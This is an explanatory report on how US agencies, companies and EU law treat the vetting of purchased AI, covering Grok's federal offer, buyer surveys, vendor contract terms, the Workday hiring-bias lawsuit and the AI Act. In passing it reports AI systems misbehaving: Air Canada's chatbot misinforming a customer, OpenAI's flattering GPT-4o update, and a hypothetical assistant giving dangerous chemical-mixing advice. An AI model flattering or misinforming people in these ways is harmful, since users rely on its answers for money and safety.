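| Google's Gemini and other Alphabet products | 33 |
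| Anthropic's Claude | 26 |
| xAI's Grok | 3 |

The three uses of Grok were limited tests or pilots at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. The commission told Reuters that its evaluation was "ongoing".

Timing explains some of the gap, because Grok was on offer for only the last three months of 2025. The inventory also excludes the Pentagon, and many of its entries have no vendor listed. Price is unlikely to explain the gap, because xAI's competitors were also charging almost nothing.

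Low use does not show that agencies rejected Grok as unsafe. A Pentagon source said that engineers avoided it partly because it was "just not the best model out there". The Department of Veterans Affairs turned down a product based on Grok because it had not met the department's requirements, according to a person familiar with the matter. Those requirements may have had nothing to do with safety. Still, at least some agencies evidently looked at the model for themselves instead of adopting it simply because GSA had made it available.

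Availability is easy to confuse with use. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned against the agreement, argues in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that the government should stop using Grok pending a full safety review. He describes it as deployed across federal agencies, but the inventory suggests that few civilian agencies had used it much.

Branch's argument about responsibility is stronger. He writes that guidance from the White House budget office requires agencies to assess an AI system's risks before they deploy it, keep evaluating it, and stop using it if new evidence reveals risks they cannot control. GSA's agreement did not relieve agencies of those duties. Branch also rejects the objection that all language models have flaws, since other companies' failures do not excuse xAI's. But an agency that needs a model still has to compare the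 available ones. For an agency that wants help drafting letters, the images are a reason to doubt how careful xAI is in general, but they provide little information about the quality of the letters.

### The position in December 2026

xAI's 42-cent offer for Grok is still open. The original OneGov deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were due to expire at the end of September 2026, although some companies had agreed to extensions (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). Grok's longer term reflects what xAI was willing to offer in 2025 and is not evidence of how GSA rates the model now.

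It is unclear whether USAi has since added Grok. GSA began charging for the platform in September, and in October one of its officials, Ryan Palmer, argued that it was worth paying for. According to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), he said that GSA handles the "boring" work of acquisition and testing so that agencies "can just rapidly turn the key". Palmer has a point about waste, because many agencies had been running separate trials to solve the same problems. GSA can sensibly test once for all agencies for hate speech or weak defences against attack, but it would find it much harder to learn in advance whether a model misreads one agency's disability claims.

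GSA now runs America.gov, a public service that uses Gemini and Grok to answer questions with information from about 29,000 government websites. President Trump launched it on 29 September (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*). Using Grok here could be consistent with GSA's earlier concerns, which were about Grok without safeguards, because the site is meant to stick to official sources. An agency would be taking a risk if it treated the site as proof that Grok is ready for other work.

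The site's first day also showed how quickly a test result can become outdated. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election, the site answered that official sources show no fraud widespread enough to change the outcome. The site began refusing political questions before Trump had finished speaking at the launch.

A new GSA contract clause deals with such changes. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause took effect on 19 October and requires vendors to disclose within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes it less truthful. The government may also test a model for safety and suspend it at any time. These powers are useful, but the clause does not require GSA to run the tests. Seven days can also be a long time, since OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update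 less than seven days after releasing it.

The clause also applies mainly to new contracts, though contracting officers can add it to existing ones, such as xAI's. If they did, xAI would owe at most 25% of the order toward the cost of removing its model after a termination for cause, or about ten cents on a 42-cent order.

### Why several approvals may count as one

Each gatekeeper answered a narrower question than the one an agency faces:

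| Gatekeeper | What it decided | What an agency could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| OneGov | The price and terms on which agencies can buy Grok | GSA found Grok safe for every agency |
| GSA's review of September 2025 | Grok 4 was usable within the safety team's guidelines | Grok is safe without those guidelines, or in later versions |
| Apple | A revised app was acceptable under the store's rules | Grok's answers are accurate and unbiased |
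| FedRAMP, which xAI was still pursuing in May 2026 | Whether a cloud service protects government data well enough | The model behaves safely |
| The Pentagon | Grok could run on its networks | Grok passed tougher tests than civilian agencies use |

Suppose an agency puts the chance that Grok is suitable for its task at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, and then learns that four gatekeepers have approved it. If each gatekeeper had independently assessed Grok for that task, and was half as likely to approve an unsuitable model as a suitable one, each approval would double the odds, bringing them to 112 to 3, or about 97%. If only one gatekeeper had examined anything relevant to the task, the odds would double once, to 14 to 3, or about 82%. If none had, the chance would still be 70%.

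These figures are invented, but an agency can find out which case applies by asking each gatekeeper what would have led it to reject the system. GSA could save agencies some of that work by publishing its test results next to its prices.

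## How companies vet the AI they buy: surveys, contracts and the Workday lawsuit

Most companies have no equivalent of GSA to test AI for them. They can run their own tests, ask the vendor for evidence, or rely on a contract to compensate them if something goes wrong. There is less evidence about what companies do than about what hospitals do, and much of it comes from firms that sell tools for supervising AI.

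### What surveys have asked

The best official figures come from British finance, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of these firms, 75% already used AI. Outside suppliers accounted for a third of the uses, up from 17% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. When asked how well they understood their AI, 46% of firms said partially and 34% said completely. The gaps in understanding came mainly from models that firms had not built themselves.

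These answers do not measure testing, since a bank can test a model it doesn't understand, just as a hospital can test a sepsis model without seeing the formula. But a bank that doesn't understand a model will have more trouble guessing where the model is likely to fail. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told a UK parliamentary committee that managers' understanding of AI models was a risk, perhaps especially when third parties supplied the models. The Bank planned to repeat the survey in 2026.

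The Bank's figures mostly describe larger, regulated firms. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites another official survey, from early 2025, which found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. That survey included many small businesses, which probably explains most of the difference.

Commercial polls include more questions about checks. WitnessAI, which sells software for monitoring AI, paid The Harris Poll to survey 300 senior US executives for *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026). Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) draws on a larger survey, but it carries the branding of Netskope, another security vendor.

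| Survey | Who answered | What they believed | What their organisations did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | 118 British financial firms | 46% only partly understood their AI | A third of AI uses came from third parties |
| WitnessAI, May to June 2026 | 100 top executives and 200 vice presidents | 91% were at least slightly concerned that AI agents increase financial risk | Of those using or piloting agents, 18% had listed and approved all of them, and 49% monitored them continuously |
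| Cybersecurity Insiders, 2026 | 1,253 security professionals | 29% were less confident in their defences than a year earlier | 28% relied entirely on the vendor's security for AI traffic between machines |

About 210 of WitnessAI's respondents used or were piloting agents, so the 18% is roughly 38 companies. WitnessAI asked, "How concerned are you that AI agents increase your organization's financial risk exposure?" This wording invites agreement, and 32 of the 91 percentage points came from people who were only slightly concerned. Answers also varied by rank. Among top executives, 68% were fully confident they could see which AI tools and agents had access to company data, compared with 46% of vice presidents, who are usually closer to the work.

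Still, 64% of the executives thought that the value of agents outweighed the risks. This looks more like a gamble than a belief that agents must be safe because vendors sell them. Rick Caccia, WitnessAI's chief executive, blamed pressure from competitors and boards, and said that both the risk and the value "were assumptions, not estimates". He also said that when a board asks about risk, the head of security points to the products the company has bought, and the top executives conclude that the risks are covered. That is close to implicit certification, but the anecdote comes from someone with a competing product to sell.

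The 28% in the Cybersecurity Insiders survey is the closest figure to a count of companies that rely on a vendor without checking. The question was about whether anyone at the company inspects the data that AI agents and other software send to each other. Another 36% could not see this data at all. Some of the 28% may have had an auditor's report or a contractual promise from the vendor, while others may have had nothing. Asked what most hindered AI security, 34% of respondents chose pressure to adopt AI faster than security staff could handle, 25% chose a lack of skills and 14% chose budgets.

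The same report exaggerates when it states that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only afterwards, because that figure includes 24% that can block some actions in advance. Ten per cent of respondents had banned agents and 34% were only experimenting with them, so some of these organisations may have had little to block.

A company also cannot test AI that it doesn't know it has. Ncontracts, which sells supplier management software, surveyed 173 financial services professionals between November 2025 and January 2026. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Risks Rank High In Ncontracts Survey* reports that 72% were only partially aware of which vendors used AI. Elsayed (2026), in *Why Third-Party AI Risk is the Hardest Governance Problem to Solve*, cites a finding from Credo AI, a seller of governance software, that 40.7% of senior leaders named third-party AI as their biggest governance challenge.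 In an IBM study, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*, 91% of leaders did not "fully" understand their dependence on AI vendors, models and infrastructure, though few managers could honestly claim to fully understand anything that large.

These surveys show that many companies supervise purchased AI loosely, and the explanations they give are haste, a shortage of skills and not knowing what is installed. None of the surveys included a question or answer option about whether respondents take a product's release as proof that it is safe.

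### What buyers accept instead of a test

Buyers typically receive contracts, an auditor's security report, answers to a security questionnaire, insurance certificates and documentation about the AI model, according to GC AI, which sells software to company lawyers. Most of these documents deal with the vendor as a business. GoGloby explains that traditional supplier reviews check whether the supplier has controls that protect systems and data, while a review of AI also has to cover how the system reaches its decisions.

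The security report is often a *SOC 2* report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for security, which is compulsory, and for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, which are optional. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of months.

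For the clinic with the app that summarises doctors' visits, a good Type II report is decent evidence that the app maker limits who can open patients' records. The clinic could hardly inspect the app maker's servers itself. But the accountant does not check the summaries against the consultations. The closest heading is processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but a vendor can leave it out. The report may also exclude the vendor's own suppliers, such as the company whose model the app uses. It often lists controls that the customer must provide, and a buyer who does not read the report will miss them.

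*ISO/IEC 42001*, an international standard from December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To earn a certificate, a company must have policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting problems. The certificate applies to this management system, within a stated scope, and not to any product, so two certified vendors could sell apps with very different error rates. The certificate is still useful to a clinic, which can ask to see the app's impact assessment and check whether anyone considered newborns.

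Questionnaires can be more specific. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a standard one for AI vendors, which GLACIS (2026) calls the de facto baseline. In October 2025 the Alliance launched an assurance scheme called STAR for AI. Vendors assess themselves at Level 1 and an outside auditor assesses them at Level 2, so a buyer who sees only the scheme's name would need to ask which level applies. Buyers can also add their own questions, such as "On how many consultations with newborns did you test this?", to which even a vague answer would be informative.

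The trade association techUK held a workshop in March 2026 with vendors, purchasing staff and lawyers. It reported that the most important questions, including those about liability and about models that change over time, were going unanswered every day in conversations with vendors.

That leaves the clinic with the vendor's brand to judge by. A famous vendor has a reputation to protect and more customers to notice faults, and it will probably still exist when the clinic needs help. But a well-known name is weak evidence that the product suits a particular clinic, as Epic's customers found with the sepsis model.

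### What the contracts promise

The law firm Honigman writes that AI vendors routinely disclaim performance warranties in their contracts, leaving deployers without recourse when a system performs badly or invents facts.

OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 supplied its services "as is" and limited its liability to the past year's fees or $100, whichever was greater. Users had to check output for accuracy before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. They could not use output about a person to make important decisions about that person, such as in employment, credit or medicine. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 also capped liability at a year's fees and made customers responsible for deciding whether the output suited their purpose. Providers often revise their standard terms, and large customers negotiate their own, so a deployer has to read the version it signed.

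These clauses contradict the idea that a product's release certifies it for the customer's use. A customer who accepts them has agreed in writing to check the product, even if no one at the company read the clauses.

New England Biz Law Update (2025) describes vendors that go further and disclaim all liability for reliance on the output, including errors, omissions and regulatory consequences. According to Loring and Sevener's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025), contracts also routinely require the customer to cover the vendor's costs if somebody sues over the results.

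A liability cap can be far smaller than the harm. If the clinic pays $500 a month and the cap is a year's fees, it can recover at most $6,000 from the app maker, or 0.6% of a $1 million settlement over a wrong dose. The cap does not bind the patient, who never signed the contract and may be able to sue the vendor directly. Courts may also set such clauses aside. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects this to be more likely where the vendor is closely involved in the service or where immunity would violate public policy.

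Copyright is the main exception to this caution. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered to defend certain paying customers against claims that the output infringes copyright. The providers chose the training data, so they are better placed than customers to judge and reduce this risk. The offers have conditions. Microsoft, for example, required customers who built their own products on its hosted OpenAI models to test them for copied material and keep the results, which is a form of local evaluation. The indemnities don't cover other kinds of errors, such as a clinic's app getting a dose wrong.

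According to a widely repeated statistic, only 17% of AI contracts include a warranty that the product will work as documented, compared with 42% of other software contracts. The figures come from *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a post by Mack for Stanford Law School's CodeX centre. State of AI, a website that repeats them, dates the post to March 2025. Mack took the data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts.

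| Term | AI contracts | Other online software contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's liability has a cap | 88% | 81% |
| The customer's liability has a cap | 38% | 44% |
| The vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| The vendor commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Two rows have the same figure, 17%, and are easy to confuse. Loring and Sevener, for example, cite the 17% for regulatory compliance.

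Mack does not state how many AI contracts TermScout compared, so it is unclear how reliable the 17% figure is. If there were 12, 17% would mean two had the warranty, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. If there were 100, the range would be about 10% to 26%, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The contracts were also sampled from TermScout's own collection, which may not resemble the market.

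Even this warranty may guarantee little. If the documentation states that summaries can contain errors and that a clinician must review them, an app that makes errors is still working as documented. The warranty would be more useful if the documentation gave an error rate for a described set of patients. Vendors object that AI's behaviour is too variable for rigid guarantees, but that is a reason to promise a rate instead of perfection. Mack suggests tying warranties to specific performance measures, with remedies such as retraining the model or crediting the customer.

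### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software for managing staff, and more than 11,500 organisations use it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and got none of them. He sued Workday rather than the employers, arguing that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

Workday replied that the employment discrimination laws did not apply to it because it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Those laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin reasoned that a company can be such an agent if an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program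 does the rejecting. She declined to treat Workday as an employment agency because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it found workers for employers.

At that stage Lin had to accept Mobley's allegations as true. Mobley alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which made it plausible that no person had made the decision.

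At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does so. The lawyer conceded that employers who didn't know about the screening could not be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the vendor were not liable either, it appeared that nobody would be. Her agency theory avoids that outcome by making the vendor liable for what it does on the employer's behalf.

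Mobley's case has since proceeded on *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action open to people over 40, and more than 15,000 have joined. The ruling was a preliminary step with what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar", although some accounts, including Loring and Sevener's, describe it as the certification of a class action. The law firm Proskauer notes that Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period.

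Lin ruled against Workday several more times in 2026. In March she held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants (HR Dive), and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that question before the case ended (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In June she allowed claims under California law and held that an agent is liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are also liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

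The ruling that best shows what buyers can learn went in Workday's favour. Workday has told the public that "we rigorously test our products" to confirm that they do not harm protected groups (ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*), and it publishes an AI fact sheet that mentions its bias testing. The plaintiffs asked for the testing data, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in May 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She found that attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and that Workday did not give up this protection by mentioning the tests outside court.

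An employer can therefore know that Workday tested its tools for bias without knowing how they performed. The secrecy does not show that the results were bad, because releasing good results could waive Workday's legal privilege over the rest. But the fact sheet gives an employer little more information than the tools' release did.

The ruling may also lead other vendors to disclose less. Maatman and colleagues, who advise companies, recommend running bias tests under lawyers' direction to keep the tests privileged. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, recommends asking vendors for documents that show how they test for bias. Each recommendation is sensible for the clients it is meant for, but the more vendors keep their tests privileged, the less employers will get when they ask for these documents.

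The plaintiffs also wanted data on the applicants. Beeler found they had not shown that Workday controlled the data, because Workday had no right to obtain it from its customers on demand. Some third parties the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to get it from Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work it out.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to reject broader classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, that the customers' recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective.

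Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to assuming that AI caused every rejection, but it is weaker evidence that the tools are harmless, because most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence. A proper test would compare success rates by age. Workday notes that the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include ages, but an analyst could estimate them from graduation dates, such as the 1995 date on Mobley's résumé.

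Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

### What remains the employer's job

Under Lin's theory, the vendor can be sued as well as the employer. As she noted, employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring to a third party. An employer's sincere belief that the vendor had checked the tool does not help it in a disparate impact case. If the tool disadvantages a racial group, for example, the employer still has to show that the tool is job-related and necessary to the business.

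American regulators rejected implicit certification for hiring tests long before employers used AI. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, employers could not show that a test was valid by citing the "general reputation" of the test or its publisher, promotional literature, sellers' credentials, or figures on how often employers used the test. The agencies presumably ruled these out because employers were offering them as evidence.

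The guidelines also contain a rough check that any employer with enough applicants can run. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, regulators will generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a vendor's tool advances 2,400 of 8,000 white applicants (30%) and 560 of 2,000 Black applicants (28%) across all its customers. The ratio is 0.93, which is above 0.8. But at one of those customers, the tool advances 120 of 400 white applicants (30%) and 15 of 100 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.5. That employer has a problem even though the vendor's test is accurate, and it could find the problem by calculating the ratio for its own applicants in a spreadsheet.

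Few employers seem to publish bias audits of their hiring tools, even when the law requires it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and post a summary. Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues looked for these summaries on the websites of 391 employers in early 2024 and found 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so a missing summary does not prove that an employer broke it or did no testing. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the penalties at up to $1,500 per violation per day.

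Federal enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue. Some states are strengthening their rules. According to Mills, a Connecticut law has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

An employer that loses might hope to recover the money from its vendor. PLUS (2026), an association for the liability insurance industry, asks how courts treat contracts that shift liability under discrimination law. Federal appeals courts have disagreed in cases about buildings that were inaccessible to disabled people. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton* (2010), the Fourth Circuit refused to let a developer pass the whole cost to its architect, because that would weaken the developer's reason to comply. In *City of Los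 Angeles v. AECOM* (2017), the Ninth Circuit let the city enforce a contract that made its contractors pay. If courts treat AI vendors similarly, an employer's protection could depend on where it is sued, even with a good contract.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows the deployer's legal position outside employment. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, according to another page of the website, and it refused to pay Moffatt.

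Air Canada suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, but whoever built it, the airline's staff could have found the mistake by asking the chatbot about each fare rule on the website.

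## European law: placing on the market, CE marking and liability from 9 December 2026

Air Canada learned only from a tribunal ruling that it was responsible for its chatbot. European Union (EU) law settles more of this in advance. It ties many duties to *placing on the market*, which means first supplying a product on the Union market in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. Before then, the makers of many products must check them against EU requirements and sign a declaration of compliance. European buyers therefore have a legal reason to treat a release as a claim about safety, but for most AI systems the duty to make that claim has not started yet.

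### Who must do what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI with the methods of product safety law, which also covers toys and lifts. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The top level contains nine banned practices. The second, *high-risk*, covers uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and judging loan applications, along with safety components in products such as surgical robots. The other two levels carry light duties or none. An app that summarises doctors' visits is not among the listed high-risk uses, so it would be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

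The Act calls the vendor a *provider*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* defines this as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. For high-risk systems, the main duties are:

| Party | Before sale or use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks, test accuracy and robustness, write documentation and instructions, complete a conformity assessment | Monitor the system, correct faults, report serious incidents |
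| Importer or distributor | Check the provider's documents and CE mark | Act if the system seems not to comply |
| Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system; in some cases, assess its effect on people's rights | Follow the instructions, watch for problems, keep logs, stop using the system if it seems dangerous |

Importers and distributors deal mostly with paperwork. Shoosmiths' *Back to basics* describes importers as a safeguard that ensures the technical documentation and declaration of conformity exist. Importers do not have to repeat the provider's tests. According to the law firm Freshfields, employers that deploy high-risk systems must tell the staff affected by them, and rejected applicants may have a right to an explanation.

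The Act allows deployers to rely on the provider's tests instead of running a local evaluation before use, provided that they follow the instructions and monitor the system. This division of work is reasonable if the provider tested the system for a use close to the deployer's.

Deployers can also take on the provider's duties without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways: putting their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants has probably changed its purpose in this way, and would have to carry out the conformity assessment itself. The original provider must normally help by providing information, but not if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If the deployer has only changed the name, a contract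 can leave the duties with the original provider, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*.

### What a CE mark proves

A *conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing that a product meets EU requirements, and a product that passes may carry the CE mark. For most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, though many buyers probably assume that an independent laboratory does it.

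The exception on that list is biometric AI, such as face recognition, which may need a *notified body*, an outside assessor approved by a member state. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the law on those products determines the procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, notes that even for these products a manufacturer can sometimes follow official technical standards instead of using a notified body.

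A CE mark on a hiring tool will therefore usually mean that the vendor has certified its own product. The mark still has some value, because the vendor must sign a declaration and keep documents that a regulator can demand, and it risks a fine if these are false. Buyers can tell when a notified body took part in the assessment because its four-digit number follows the mark. The absence of a mark is harder to interpret, because a provider may decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. The provider must then record its reasons and register the system, but it needs no CE mark.

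Even an outside assessment can miss fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold CE-marked breast implants, and its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had assessed the design file and PIP's quality system. The file described medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

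TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but had never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for compensation. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to inspect devices, examine business records or make surprise visits. It had to investigate only if there was evidence that a device might not comply, and national law would determine whether it owed patients compensation. The Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

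The CE mark on a PIP implant showed that TÜV had approved a design and a system for making it, but not that the implant in a particular patient matched the design. EU law now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to device makers at least once every five years, which would make a fraud like PIP's harder to hide.

Even if everyone is honest, later updates or a customer's own instructions can make an AI product in use different from the one somebody assessed.

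### High-risk systems on sale without an assessment

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, exams and credit
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device

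Until then, vendors can sell these systems in Europe without the AI Act's conformity assessment. The vendor of a hiring tool sold this month need not have tested it for anything the Act will require, though a company that buys it may well assume it has been vetted under European law. An AI medical device may already carry a CE mark, but that mark indicates conformity with medical device law, not the AI Act.

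Some systems will go without the assessment for much longer. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling it without certification as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2032, next to a rival from January 2028 that had to pass the assessment. A buyer could not tell from their availability which one had been assessed. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

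A significant change to the design ends the exemption. This is sensible because a changed product needs a new check, but it also gives vendors a reason to delay major improvements or describe them as minor.

An EU ban on "nudify" systems like those researchers found in Apple's and Google's stores took effect on schedule on 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended to make such images, as well as other systems if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A general photo editor without reasonable safeguards could therefore be illegal to place on the market, even if its developer never advertised the feature.

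### Duties on general-purpose models

Labs that supply general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. They must also tell companies that build these models into their own systems about the models' abilities and limits. Some open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duties.

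Labs have further duties for the most capable models because of what the Act calls *systemic risk*, which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Labs must test these models, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Labs already cover much of this in their system cards.

There is no CE mark for general-purpose models, and they don't need approval before release. These provisions also give many deployers no right to information about the model. The company that makes the clinic's app can ask the lab for documentation because it builds the model into a product, but the clinic has no such right because it only subscribes to the app.

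The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, says that the Commission sent companies its first requests for information about three weeks later. The recipients reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Commission may learn from the answers how well the labs' checks work, but customers will benefit only if it publishes some of what it learns.

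### The new product liability directive

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm, while the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers compensation. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Like strict liability in the United States, it does not require an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the adopted text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is now expressly a product. The preamble includes AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud. American courts are still debating whether software is a product.

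A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large may expect, not what one buyer believed. They take into account how the maker presented the product, its foreseeable use and misuse, and whether it can learn new behaviour after the sale. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so telling users to check every answer will not be enough by itself. A CE mark is not a general defence, whereas full FDA approval protected Medtronic from Charles Riegel's claims.

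The old law largely judged a product as it was when the manufacturer first supplied it. Under the new law, the manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise later from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A manufacturer normally has control for as long as it can send updates. If an update like OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o caused an injury, the developer could not avoid liability by showing that the original model had been safe.

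An update can count as a new product if it changes the risks in ways the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. An assistant that went on sale in 2025 might therefore come under the new rules after a big enough update in 2027. Companies and claimants will probably disagree about which updates are big enough.

Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them in several ways:

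- **Disclosure.** Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Broken safety rules.** The court also presumes a defect if the product violated mandatory requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- **Obvious malfunction.** The same applies if the product plainly failed in ordinary use, like a bottle that explodes.
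- **Excessive difficulty.** If the technology makes proof too hard, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI works.

Companies can rebut each of these presumptions. The postponement of the AI Act also weakens the second, because a vendor cannot break high-risk requirements that do not apply yet.

Disclosure could reveal test results that buyers never see. In the American lawsuit against Workday, legal privilege kept the company's bias tests secret. The directive protects privilege too, but the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that many member states do not extend it to in-house lawyers.

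Making claims easier to prove should also make vendors more careful, because they can expect to pay for a larger share of the injuries their products cause. A release in Europe may then gradually become better evidence that a product won't injure anyone.

### One injury and its possible defendants

Suppose a Lithuanian chain of hardware shops launches an AI assistant under its own brand in January 2027. The assistant runs on an American lab's model, which the chain rents through a cloud platform. Lina, a customer, asks whether she can mix two cleaning products, and the assistant says she can. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which damages her lungs. Her medical bills and lost wages come to €30,000.

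| Company | Is it liable to Lina? | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware chain | Yes, as the manufacturer, because the assistant carries its name | The assistant was not defective |
| The lab | Yes, if the model was defective and made the assistant defective | The chain's design or instructions caused the defect |
| The lab's EU importer or authorised representative | Yes, alongside a lab based outside the EU | Much the same as the lab's |
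| The cloud platform, if it is only a distributor | Only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked | It named one |

The chain's belief that the lab had tested the model makes no difference to Lina's claim. She can claim the whole €30,000 from the chain or from the lab, and the two can then argue about who should bear it. No contract can limit what they owe her, but the contract between them may limit how much one can recover from the other. If the chain paid the lab €5,000 last year and their contract caps the lab's liability at a year's fees, the chain could end up paying €25,000.

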